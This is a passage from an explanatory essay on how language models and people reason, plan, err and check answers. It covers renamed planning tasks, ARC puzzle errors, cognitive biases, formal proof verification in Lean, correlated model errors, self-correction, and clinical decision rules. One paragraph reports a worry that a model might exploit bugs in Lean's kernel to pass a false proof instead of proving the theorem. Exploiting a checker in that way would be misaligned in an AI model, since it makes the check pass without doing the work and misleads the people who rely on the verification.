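The researchers then replaced the name of every action, property and object with a random string. A "drive" action, for example, kept its conditions and effects but lost its name. This makes no difference to an ordinary planner, which uses only the formal rules. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved:

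| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planner tested | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Familiar words clearly help GPT-5 solve tasks. When random strings replaced them, it solved fewer tasks in all eight domains, and its total fell by about a quarter. Someone who reads "truck", "package" and "drive" knows to load the package before the truck leaves, but a solver given random strings has to work this out from the rules.

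Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks, but its reasoning was substantially longer on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. Its score therefore understates how much familiar words reduce the reasoning it needs.

The results show that the best models don't plan only by matching words. Memory may still play a part, because renaming leaves the structure of a problem intact. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the domains from their rules alone, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. It may have used strategies learned from similar problems.

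But recognition can't explain the whole result. Gemini's total fell from 104 tasks to 97 in the four domains it recognised, and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised. If recognition had kept its score up, the total should have fallen more in the unrecognised domains. Differences this small also involve some luck, since Gemini solved four more delivery tasks with the random names than with the original ones.

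For the blocks tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This strategy is safe, but it wastes moves by taking apart stacks that are already correct. It worked because any valid plan counted as a solution. Corrêa and colleagues note that ordinary planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible. These planners also use far less computing power, often solving a task in seconds on a single processor core.

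Some of the models wrote valid plans hundreds of steps long, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729 steps. The failures on the Tower of Hanoi therefore don't reflect a general inability to write out long solutions.

Good results on whole plans can hide a weakness. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave smaller open models 1,040 questions about separate parts of planning. Larger models and longer reasoning improved results on questions about single steps, such as whether an action is possible and what it would change, but made little difference on questions about the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions could reach a given state. A model can therefore be good at following a plan but poor at recognising that no plan exists. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so stronger ones may not share this weakness.

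### Shared mistakes in abstract puzzles

Mistakes can also reveal which rule a solver used. The puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) suit this purpose. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid by colouring the answer cell by cell. Since there are no options to choose from, two people are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer by chance.

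Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 260 people 75 puzzles that required inferring abstract rules. Participants solved most of them within three attempts, but on some puzzles many people submitted identical wrong grids. In one puzzle, which asked for the missing part of a rotating pattern, 54 people gave the right answer on their first attempt, fewer than the number who gave one of three particular wrong answers.

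In another puzzle, people had to turn every group of fewer than three connected tiles green. Those who gave a common wrong answer mostly drew it as directly as others drew the right one, so they seem to have applied a definite but mistaken rule rather than guessed.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such rules automatically. They began with a short program that solves a puzzle correctly and asked a language model to suggest small changes that would produce a particular wrong answer. They ran each changed program and kept it only if it reproduced that answer, with a small allowance for slips on larger grids. This worked for about half of the human errors they studied.

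The recovered rules were usually too simple. On the puzzles with solutions written by people, the programs for wrong answers were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The method tends to shorten programs, so the researchers also applied it to right answers, and those programs were only 5% shorter.

About a fifth of the errors that could be reproduced came from rules that fit some of the examples but not all. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and the rest blue. The most frequent mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which works in the first two examples but not in the third. On the same set of puzzles, rules that fit only some of the examples were more than twice as likely to fit the first example or examples as the last.

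This looks like satisficing. People may find a rule, check it against the examples in order, and stop too soon. But puzzle designers may also put the simplest examples first. An over-simple rule would then fit the early examples however people checked it. A further 1.7% of the reproduced errors came from rules that differed from the intended rule only on the test grid. These rules fit every example, so nothing in the examples shows that they are wrong.

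### How machine errors compare

LeGris and colleagues applied the same method to two reasoning models. Qwen3.5-27B solved 81% of 400 puzzles. GPT-OSS-120B solved 72% at its high reasoning setting, 51% at medium and 25% at low. People solve about 60% on their first attempt.

The models also made mistakes by oversimplifying, and GPT-OSS-120B oversimplified more when it reasoned less. Its rules were 19% shorter than those in the comparison group at the high reasoning setting and 29% shorter at the low one. The most common error for both people and models was using the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of how often it appears.

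However, people and models tend to fail on different puzzles. On a scale where 1 means two groups find the same puzzles hard and 0 means there is no relation, people and the models scored between 0.30 and 0.34, while the models scored between 0.49 and 0.82 with one another. When they made mistakes, the models were more likely to add unnecessary arithmetic, and people were more likely to leave out a drawing or colouring step.

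The method shows only that a rule would have produced the solver's answer, not how the solver arrived at the rule. It also misses errors in which the solver made the rule too complicated, because the changes can shorten the original program but not lengthen it. Simple mistakes may therefore be less dominant than they appear here.

### Which human biases remain

Early language models made many of the mistakes that Tversky and Kahneman had found in people. One is the *conjunction fallacy*, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. After reading about a politically active woman called Linda, many people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-3 made the same mistake.

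Models can pick up such errors from their training text. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), training on human ratings can then strengthen the errors because the raters have biases too.

Some biases weakened as models improved, but not steadily. One 2023 study found that several intuitive errors had faded or vanished between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 ignored base rates and made conjunction errors about as often as people do. In a more recent study, cited in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), GPT-5 made conjunction errors in 18.8% of its judgements, compared with 58.5% for people.

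In Jhang's experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave almost exactly the right answers when a problem clearly stated the base rate and the accuracy of a test. Suppose a condition affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, the test flags 90 who have the condition and 990 who don't. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 90/1,080, or 8.3%, chance of having the condition, though a person who ignored the base rate might say 90%.

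Clear numbers make this easier. In a small follow-up, Jhang put the same kind of information into stories, and the models' answers were wrong by an average of 11 percentage points for the older GPT-4o mini and 30 for the small Qwen3-8B.

The evidence on anchoring is mixed. Jhang showed models a number from a random generator, either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5, then asked for an estimate. On Jhang's scale, 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the estimates moved as much as the number did. For a true value of 100, a model that answered 110 after the high number and 91 after the low one would score about 0.23. Qwen3-8B scored 0.95, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed very little effect.

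*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found anchoring in all seven models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, an irrelevant number moved their answers by about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale. Part of the disagreement with Jhang may come from the questions. Jhang's were factual, so a model that had learned the answer could give it despite the anchor, whereas Kraishan's called for managers' judgements, which have no set answer to learn. Jhang's models were also newer.

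The models in Kraishan's study showed the reverse of some other human biases. People tend to choose differently when the same options are framed as gains or as losses, and the models did too, but in the opposite direction. They also tended to go against the human pattern on loss aversion, confirmation bias and *escalation of commitment* (sticking with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it). With only five questions per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for the effect of framing options as gains or losses. The models showed no clear sign of availability bias.

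A model that reverses the human bias is still biased, because the wording of the options should make no difference. Jhang found a similar reversal of hindsight bias, people's tendency to overstate how predictable an event was once they learn how it turned out. Four of the configurations Jhang tested gave slightly lower probabilities when given the outcome than without it. Training that discourages human mistakes might cause such overcorrection, but neither study tested this.

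Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases in Kraishan's tests, although most of the models reasoned only briefly. Telling a model to restate the numbers in the question reduced anchoring slightly on all five anchoring questions, but five questions are too few to be sure that the instruction works.

### Longer reasoning about the unexpected

An implicit association test measures how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. People are usually faster when the pairs match a common stereotype. Messi Lee and Calvin Lai's *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025) reported a similar pattern in reasoning models, which worked longer on material that contradicts stereotypes.

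A stereotype that shapes a reasoning model's early guess doesn't necessarily bias its final answer. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models form an early guess about the answer and tend to reason for longer when later steps contradict it. The extra reasoning could correct a stereotyped guess, but it could also be wasted and leave the answer unchanged, so the length of the reasoning alone can't show whether the final answer is biased.

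*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that turning on a model's reasoning reduced social bias by up to 91% in some settings. The size of the effect depended on the type of model and the stereotype, and the effect was different for associations unrelated to social groups.

### Imitation or approximate reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether language models' use of heuristics amounts to reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts models' collapse in accuracy on simple puzzles with their gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sceptics think models learn shortcuts that imitate reasoning on familiar problems. Others think models reason approximately, as people also do when an exact method would take too long.

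*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives an example of a shortcut. Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the fifteen puzzle, all starting from randomly scrambled boards. The model then solved 99.9% of 3,000 new scrambled boards, far more than it could have solved from memory, since the puzzle has over ten trillion positions.

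But Bhatia's model failed on a board one move from the goal. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, then lost by trying to move a tile that could not move. It also failed to recognise a board that was already solved. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the goal, so the training examples almost certainly included very few like these. A* with the Manhattan distance would solve the one-move board immediately, because it compares each position with the goal. The model had instead learned which moves usually come next in a solution, which was enough for nearly every board it trained on.

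Language models may be reasoning approximately, since people also settle for rules that are too simple, and both can do better with more effort. GPT-OSS-120B solved nearly three times as many ARC puzzles at its high reasoning setting as at its low one. A fixed set of memorised answers would not produce this improvement. Gemini's success with random names is also hard to explain by familiar wording, and we can infer little about a much larger model from a small one trained on a single puzzle.

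If a solver reasons approximately, its errors should become more common as problems get harder and less common as it works longer. If it relies on shortcuts, its errors should depend more on how much a problem differs from its training. Current models show both patterns. GPT-OSS-120B improved with effort, while GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer problems when only the names changed. Bhatia's model shows that a test made up of hard problems can miss a failure on the easiest one, whereas a person who can solve a badly scrambled fifteen puzzle can also solve one that needs a single move.

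## Checking answers and knowing when to think longer

When a language model answers an arithmetic problem in one step, nothing checks its answer for mistakes. A separate procedure, called a *verifier*, can catch some mistakes by testing each answer before anyone uses it. How much this helps depends on how often the verifier is wrong and whether it makes the same mistakes as the model.

### Proposing and checking

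The usual arrangement is a loop:

1. The solver proposes an answer, using whatever heuristics it has.
2. The verifier tests the answer.
3. If the answer passes, the loop returns it. If it fails, the solver tries again, sometimes with a report of what went wrong.
4. If time or attempts run out, the loop returns nothing.

A verifier is *sound* if it never passes a wrong answer. Suppose a solver is right on 20% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. If it answers once without a check, it is wrong 80% of the time. With ten attempts and a sound verifier that also passes every right answer, it succeeds 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time and returns nothing the other 11%. With twenty attempts, it succeeds 99% of the time. Bad heuristics still slow the search and leave more problems unsolved, but the verifier prevents the solver from returning wrong answers.

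In practice, repeated attempts at a problem are rarely independent. If a solver lacks the idea that the problem needs, its hundredth attempt may fail for the same reason as its first.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The loop is most useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with mathematical proofs written for a computer. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that a computer normally checks it.

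On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It says that all the zeros, apart from a known series of simple ones, lie on a single line. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. They had confirmed four things:

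- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The theorem at the end of the proof is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

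The mathematician Michael Rubinstein separately checked the proof (Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of check.

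As with the Logic Theorist, poor hunches could have delayed or prevented the discovery, but they could not have made an invalid step valid. But a checker is also a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that every proof must pass, and in other checkers. AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen a model try this without being asked to. He responded by writing con-leche, a checker with its own formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is sound. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

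### Checking the wrong statement

A formal check covers only what someone has formally stated. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The post gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right and compiles. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false.

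People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added a condition that no number can meet, the theorem would be trivially true, and a perfect checker would accept a one-line proof.

The code may also prove something other than what the paper announces. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered the main results, so this was not deception, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily be misled.

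Someone therefore has to read the statement, which can be a lot of work. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement was already in Mathlib. But a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change its meaning. Similarly, programs that check plans can confirm that a plan works under the rules they were given, but not that those rules describe the real building or road.

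### Verifiers that make mistakes

Most questions have no formal statement to check an answer against. Software tests, a person with limited time or another language model may check it instead, but each sometimes passes a wrong answer.

Suppose a verifier passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a solver gives 10,000 answers and 20% are wrong, the verifier passes 7,600 right answers and 200 wrong ones. About 2.6% of the accepted answers are then wrong. The same verifier does much worse when the solver is usually wrong:

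| Wrong before checking | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Wrong among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,600 | 200 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 9.5% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 800 | 29.6% |
| 99% | 95 | 990 | 91.2% |

Almost every attempt at a very hard problem is wrong, so most of the answers accepted by a verifier that looks reliable on easy problems will be wrong too. A sound verifier is therefore especially important for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

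A second verifier with the same error rates can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. It then passes only 20 of the 200 wrong answers in the table's first row and 7,220 of the 7,600 right ones, which cuts the error rate from 2.6% to about 0.3%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it passes everything the first one passed, and the error rate doesn't change.

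A language model that judges other models often shares their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of some models to mark the answers of others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as right when they matched its own. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

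### Voting and shared mistakes

A system without a verifier can ask several solvers the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose three solvers are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the solvers always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

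Real solvers fall in between. Suppose all three solvers fail on the same tenth of the questions and err independently on the rest, where each is right 8 times in 9. Each solver is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is right about 87% of the time. Adding more solvers would bring the majority's accuracy closer to 90% but never above it.

Kim and colleagues measured how often language models make the same errors on two public leaderboards. On one, which had 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Picking wrong options at random would have produced a match a third of the time. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Some of the agreement probably reflects the questions, since one wrong option is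 often more tempting than the others.

Taking a majority vote among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

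The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and their vote beat 11 of them. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true only in comparison with the best models, so a user who doesn't know which model is best could still gain from voting. But a vote among 15 independent solvers, each right 75% of the time, would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors removed most of the possible benefit.

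The researchers also note that 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

Choosing models that work differently can recover some of the lost benefit. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by their replies to open-ended prompts. They compressed replies separately and in pairs, using a program like those that make zip files. Two replies have a lot of structure in common if they compress much better together than separately. They then corrected for the replies' length and the characters in them.

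They used this measure to pick varied groups of five models and tested the groups on ten other sets of questions. By majority vote, the varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups whose members were equally accurate. The varied groups also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 against 71.6. The improvement is real but small, perhaps because the models did not vary much to begin with.

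### Asking a model to correct itself

Asking the same model to recheck its answer takes fewer resources. Rechecking adds no new evidence, so any benefit must come from making better use of the information the model already has.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models and counted the changes in both directions. If *A* is the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

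change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *r* − *A* × *h*.

On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points from a starting point of only 17%. At the same rates, a model that started above about 65% would have become less accurate.

Results varied between tasks. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on yes-or-no questions about a text, and for 10 of the 28 tested on the mathematics problems. On the reading questions, Zhang also found that prompts pushing a model harder to change its answer made it change more right answers to wrong ones, and that these extra errors outnumbered the extra corrections.

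Revision works best when the model can check its own answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must make a formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Finding the right settings can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94% on these puzzles after revising, and made no right answers wrong. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the same model corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so revising made it slightly worse.

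Haiku also did worse at Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner find certain words. When asked to reconsider, Haiku replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, which suggests that it took the request as a reason to change the clue without checking whether the clue was good.

Models can also miss an error because it is in their own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. A model that corrected 80% of the mistakes in the user's message but 28% of those in its own answer would have a *blind spot* of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without long reasoning. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89%.

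This shows that the models were often able to correct the planted mistakes but did not. Their natural mistakes were harder to fix. When Tsui showed models their own real errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4% to 11%. The blind spot may therefore explain only a small part of why models fail to correct themselves.

### Choosing between a fast and a slow solver

Checking and revising every answer wastes effort on easy questions, so some systems add a controller that decides when to think longer. Soar similarly deliberates only after reaching an impasse. SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), inspired by Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive and slow, deliberate thinking, has a separate component for this decision.

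Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, used SOFAI to find routes across a nine-by-nine grid. For each move, it works as follows:

1. A fast solver proposes a move based on past routes and gives its confidence in it.
2. The controller accepts the move at once if the system has enough experience of that square, the route is going about as well as usual, and the confidence is high enough.
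3. If any of these tests fails, the controller checks how often it has used the slow solver on that square. If it has rarely done so, it chooses between the two solvers at random.
4. Otherwise, it estimates how much better the slow solver's move would be and what share of the remaining time it would take. It calls the slow solver if there is enough time and the improvement divided by that share is above a threshold.

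Suppose the controller predicts a score of −60 for the fast solver's move and −30 for the slow solver's. The slow solver needs 2 of the remaining 10 seconds. The controller divides the expected improvement by the share of remaining time, which gives 30/0.2 = 150. With a threshold of 100, it calls the slow solver. If only 4 seconds remained, the result would be 30/0.5 = 60, and it would accept the fast move. This is a rough version of Russell and Wefald's value of a computation. The random choice in step 3 lets the controller explore, as noise does in ACT-R.

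In the test, the penalty was 4 points for each move and 50 for breaking a rule, such as entering a forbidden square, and reaching the goal earned 10. One move in ten, at random, did not go as intended. Ganapini and colleagues report that combining the solvers produced better scores and took less time overall. The system relied mostly on the slow solver at first, then moved to the fast one as it gained experience. Because the slow solver modelled how people weigh options rather than finding the best route, the better scores do not mean the routes were close to the best possible.

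Later versions applied the same design to other problems. Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Slow Planning*, found that the design solved a wider range of planning problems than leading planners, with a balance between time and accuracy that they considered acceptable. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a reasoning model as the slow solver and argues that adding a controller can outperform a reasoning model alone.

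### When the controller is wrong

SOFAI's controller relies on its own heuristics. If the fast solver is confident but wrong on a familiar square, and the route has gone well so far, the controller accepts the move without estimating what the slow solver could add. Its records can also mislead if the grid changes.

Even a simple test of how a route is going can give the wrong answer. The published procedure divides the route's score so far by the usual score at its current square, and treats a low ratio as a bad sign. But scores in this grid are negative until the goal, so a route at −20 where −40 is normal gets a ratio of only 0.5 and is marked as bad, although it is going well. The test would need to allow for the sign of the scores.

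Language models now make similar choices about effort. In 2025, OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT that sends each message to a quick model or a reasoning model. A reasoning model also controls how long it thinks before answering, and it can stop too soon. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested seemed to do this on the hardest puzzles.

Zhang tested controllers that use a model's first answer to decide whether to ask for a revision. On the reading questions, 80.8% of Qwen2.5 7B's first answers were right. Revising all of them lowered accuracy to 72.3%, while revising only those the controller selected raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder 30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the controller left it at 56.1%. These results are exploratory, since the surviving records don't confirm that every controller was tested on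 new questions.

A controller can also be wrong about which solver is better. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) used a model's confidence to decide which questions to pass from GPT-4.1 mini to the larger GPT-4.1. Using the smaller model every time would have been better, because the larger one was more consistent on these questions but no more accurate.

### Declining to answer

Sometimes a solver should decline to answer because neither a quick answer nor a slow one is good enough. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining scores 0. A solver that is right with probability *p* should answer only if *p* − 4(1 − *p*) is above zero, so *p* must be more than 80%. If wrong answers lose no points, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than declining, so a test that counts only right answers rewards models for never declining.

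To apply such a rule, the solver needs to know how likely it is to be right. Its confidence is *calibrated* if it matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But a solver can be perfectly calibrated and still have no way to tell which questions to decline, for example if it answers every yes-or-no question with 50% confidence and is right half the time.

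A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from OpenAI models, with 50 attempts at each question. For 77% of the graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts gave the same answer. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Under the scoring rule above, answering all of these questions would have lost an average of 1.4 points per question.

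The model's agreement with itself averaged 89% across all the science questions, but its majority answer was right only 48% of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 79% and 58%. Repeating a question removes random slips, but a model with a consistent misconception will still agree with itself. GPT-4.1 is an old model by late 2026, but Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller check that included Claude Opus 4.7.

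The instructions can also discourage a model from declining to answer. In the Colombian study, models had to cite a specific law or ruling to support their written answers, without looking anything up. Only about half of these citations were correct. The rest were to the wrong law or ruling, or to one that did not exist.

A group of models can decline to answer a question when too few of them agree. Tieman and Markou tried requiring four of the five models to agree instead of three. Models in the varied groups disagreed more often, so those groups declined more questions than the other groups. But they were no more accurate on the questions they answered.

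## Reliability when a wrong choice is costly

A program can decline to answer a hard question, but a doctor with a patient in the emergency department still has to do something. The doctor can follow a rule of thumb or spend longer on the case. Spending longer pays if

reduction in the chance of error × cost of an error > cost of the extra time.

Suppose a second reading of a scan costs $10 and lowers the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 5% to 3%. On average it saves 2% of the cost of an error, so it is worth paying for only if an error costs more than $500. For its $10, the hospital saves an average of $4 if an error costs $200 and $1,000 if an error costs $50,000.

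Each further step usually removes less error, so more must be at stake to justify it. In the drift-diffusion example, where the drift and the noise were both 1, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than about 12 units of time. Raising it from 2 to 3 is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than about 68. Extra thought that relies on the same misleading evidence as the first guess removes no error, so it isn't worth the time however much is at stake.

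### What average accuracy hides

*Sensitivity* and *specificity* describe a medical test better than its overall accuracy does. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

In a group of 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have a dangerous illness, a rule that sends everyone home is right 99% of the time, but its sensitivity is zero. A rule that flags all 10 along with 90 healthy people is right only 91% of the time. If a missed illness causes 1,000 units of harm and a false alarm causes 5, the first rule causes 10,000 units and the second causes 450.

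Accuracy also doesn't measure whether anyone can undo a mistake. A driver who takes a wrong turn can go back, and learns something about the road. But if a procedure works 99% of the time and causes a permanent disaster the other 1%, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 uses is 63%.

If people ask a program ten million questions a day and it makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 answers, it will make about 1,000 serious mistakes a day. It will also tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of case everywhere. Doctors at different hospitals overlook different things, so a second doctor may notice what the first one missed, but a second hospital using the same program probably won't.

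### The Ottawa ankle rules

Doctors use the Ottawa ankle rules to decide who needs an X-ray after an ankle injury. A patient needs one if either ankle bone is tender along its back edge or at its tip, or if the patient can't put weight on the foot. Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani (2006), in *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran*, note that only about 15% of people with these injuries have a significant fracture, yet doctors nearly always order an X-ray.

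Patients the rules flag get an X-ray, which shows whether the bone is broken. The rest go home without one, based on the rules alone, so a missed fracture won't be found unless the patient comes back.

Gomes, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*, pooled 15 studies covering 8,560 adults in 13 countries. The rules caught 91% of fractures, compared with 99.4% of those in adults in a 2017 review. The table shows the pooled result, four of the individual studies, and Yazdani and colleagues' separate test in Iran:

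| Patients | Fractures | Missed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 37 | 0 | 100% | 40.5% |
| China | 63 | 2 | 97% | 46% |
| Turkey | 318 | 83 | 74% | 69% |
| US soldiers in South Korea | 10 | 3 | 70% | 74% |
| Australia, X-ray referrals | 74 | 30 | 59% | 37% |
| All 15 pooled studies | 1,400 | 130 | 91% | 25% |

The Turkish, South Korean and Australian studies account for 116 of the 130 missed fractures. In the other studies combined, the rules caught 984 of 998 fractures, or 98.6%.

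There are reasons to treat those three studies separately. The Turkish one used modified criteria and counted fractures in other parts of the foot. Soldiers may report their symptoms differently from other patients, for example because they want to get back to training. The Australian audit, *Adequacy of clinical information in X-ray referrals for traumatic ankle injury* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2020), relied on what doctors had written when they requested an X-ray. A doctor who found a tender bone but didn't write it down would make the rules appear to miss a fracture. The low figures are therefore weak evidence against the rules, but they show how performance can drop when people apply a rule differently or keep poor notes.

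The perfect result from Iran is also less certain than it looks, because a rule that misses 5% of fractures would still catch all 37 in about 15% of samples that size.

Among 1,000 people, 150 of whom have a fracture, a rule with the pooled figures would miss about 14 fractures and spare 226 people an X-ray, so about 6% of the people it cleared would have a fracture. With the 2017 review's figures, it would miss one fracture and spare about 275 people. *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle* (Bachmann and colleagues, 2003) pooled 27 studies and estimated that people cleared by the rules had a less than 1.4% chance of a fracture, which is closer to the second result.

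An accurate rule is useful only if it changes what doctors do. When Ian Stiell and colleagues introduced the rules at one Canadian hospital in the 1990s, ankle X-rays fell by 28%, while they rose by 2% at a comparison hospital. But Gomes and colleagues report that Bachmann's review found no significant change in doctors' behaviour overall. Possible reasons include easy access to X-rays and fear of being sued. A doctor who expects to be blamed for a missed fracture, but not for an unnecessary X-ray, weighs those errors differently from the hospital.

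### Rules for suspected heart attacks

At a rural hospital in Michigan, doctors sent about 90% of patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit, but only 25% of those admitted had actually had one. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, tried to improve these decisions by giving trainee doctors cards with charts for calculating each patient's risk. They handed out the cards and took them away in alternate weeks, expecting better decisions when the doctors had them.

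The trial failed because decisions improved as soon as the researchers had explained the charts, before anyone used them. The doctors seemed to have learned which signs mattered without needing the exact probabilities. Green and Mehr then wrote a fast-and-frugal tree with three questions:

1. Does the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, show a change in a part called the ST segment? If so, send the patient to coronary care.
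2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, use an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of a few other warning signs? If so, send them to coronary care, and otherwise use an ordinary bed.

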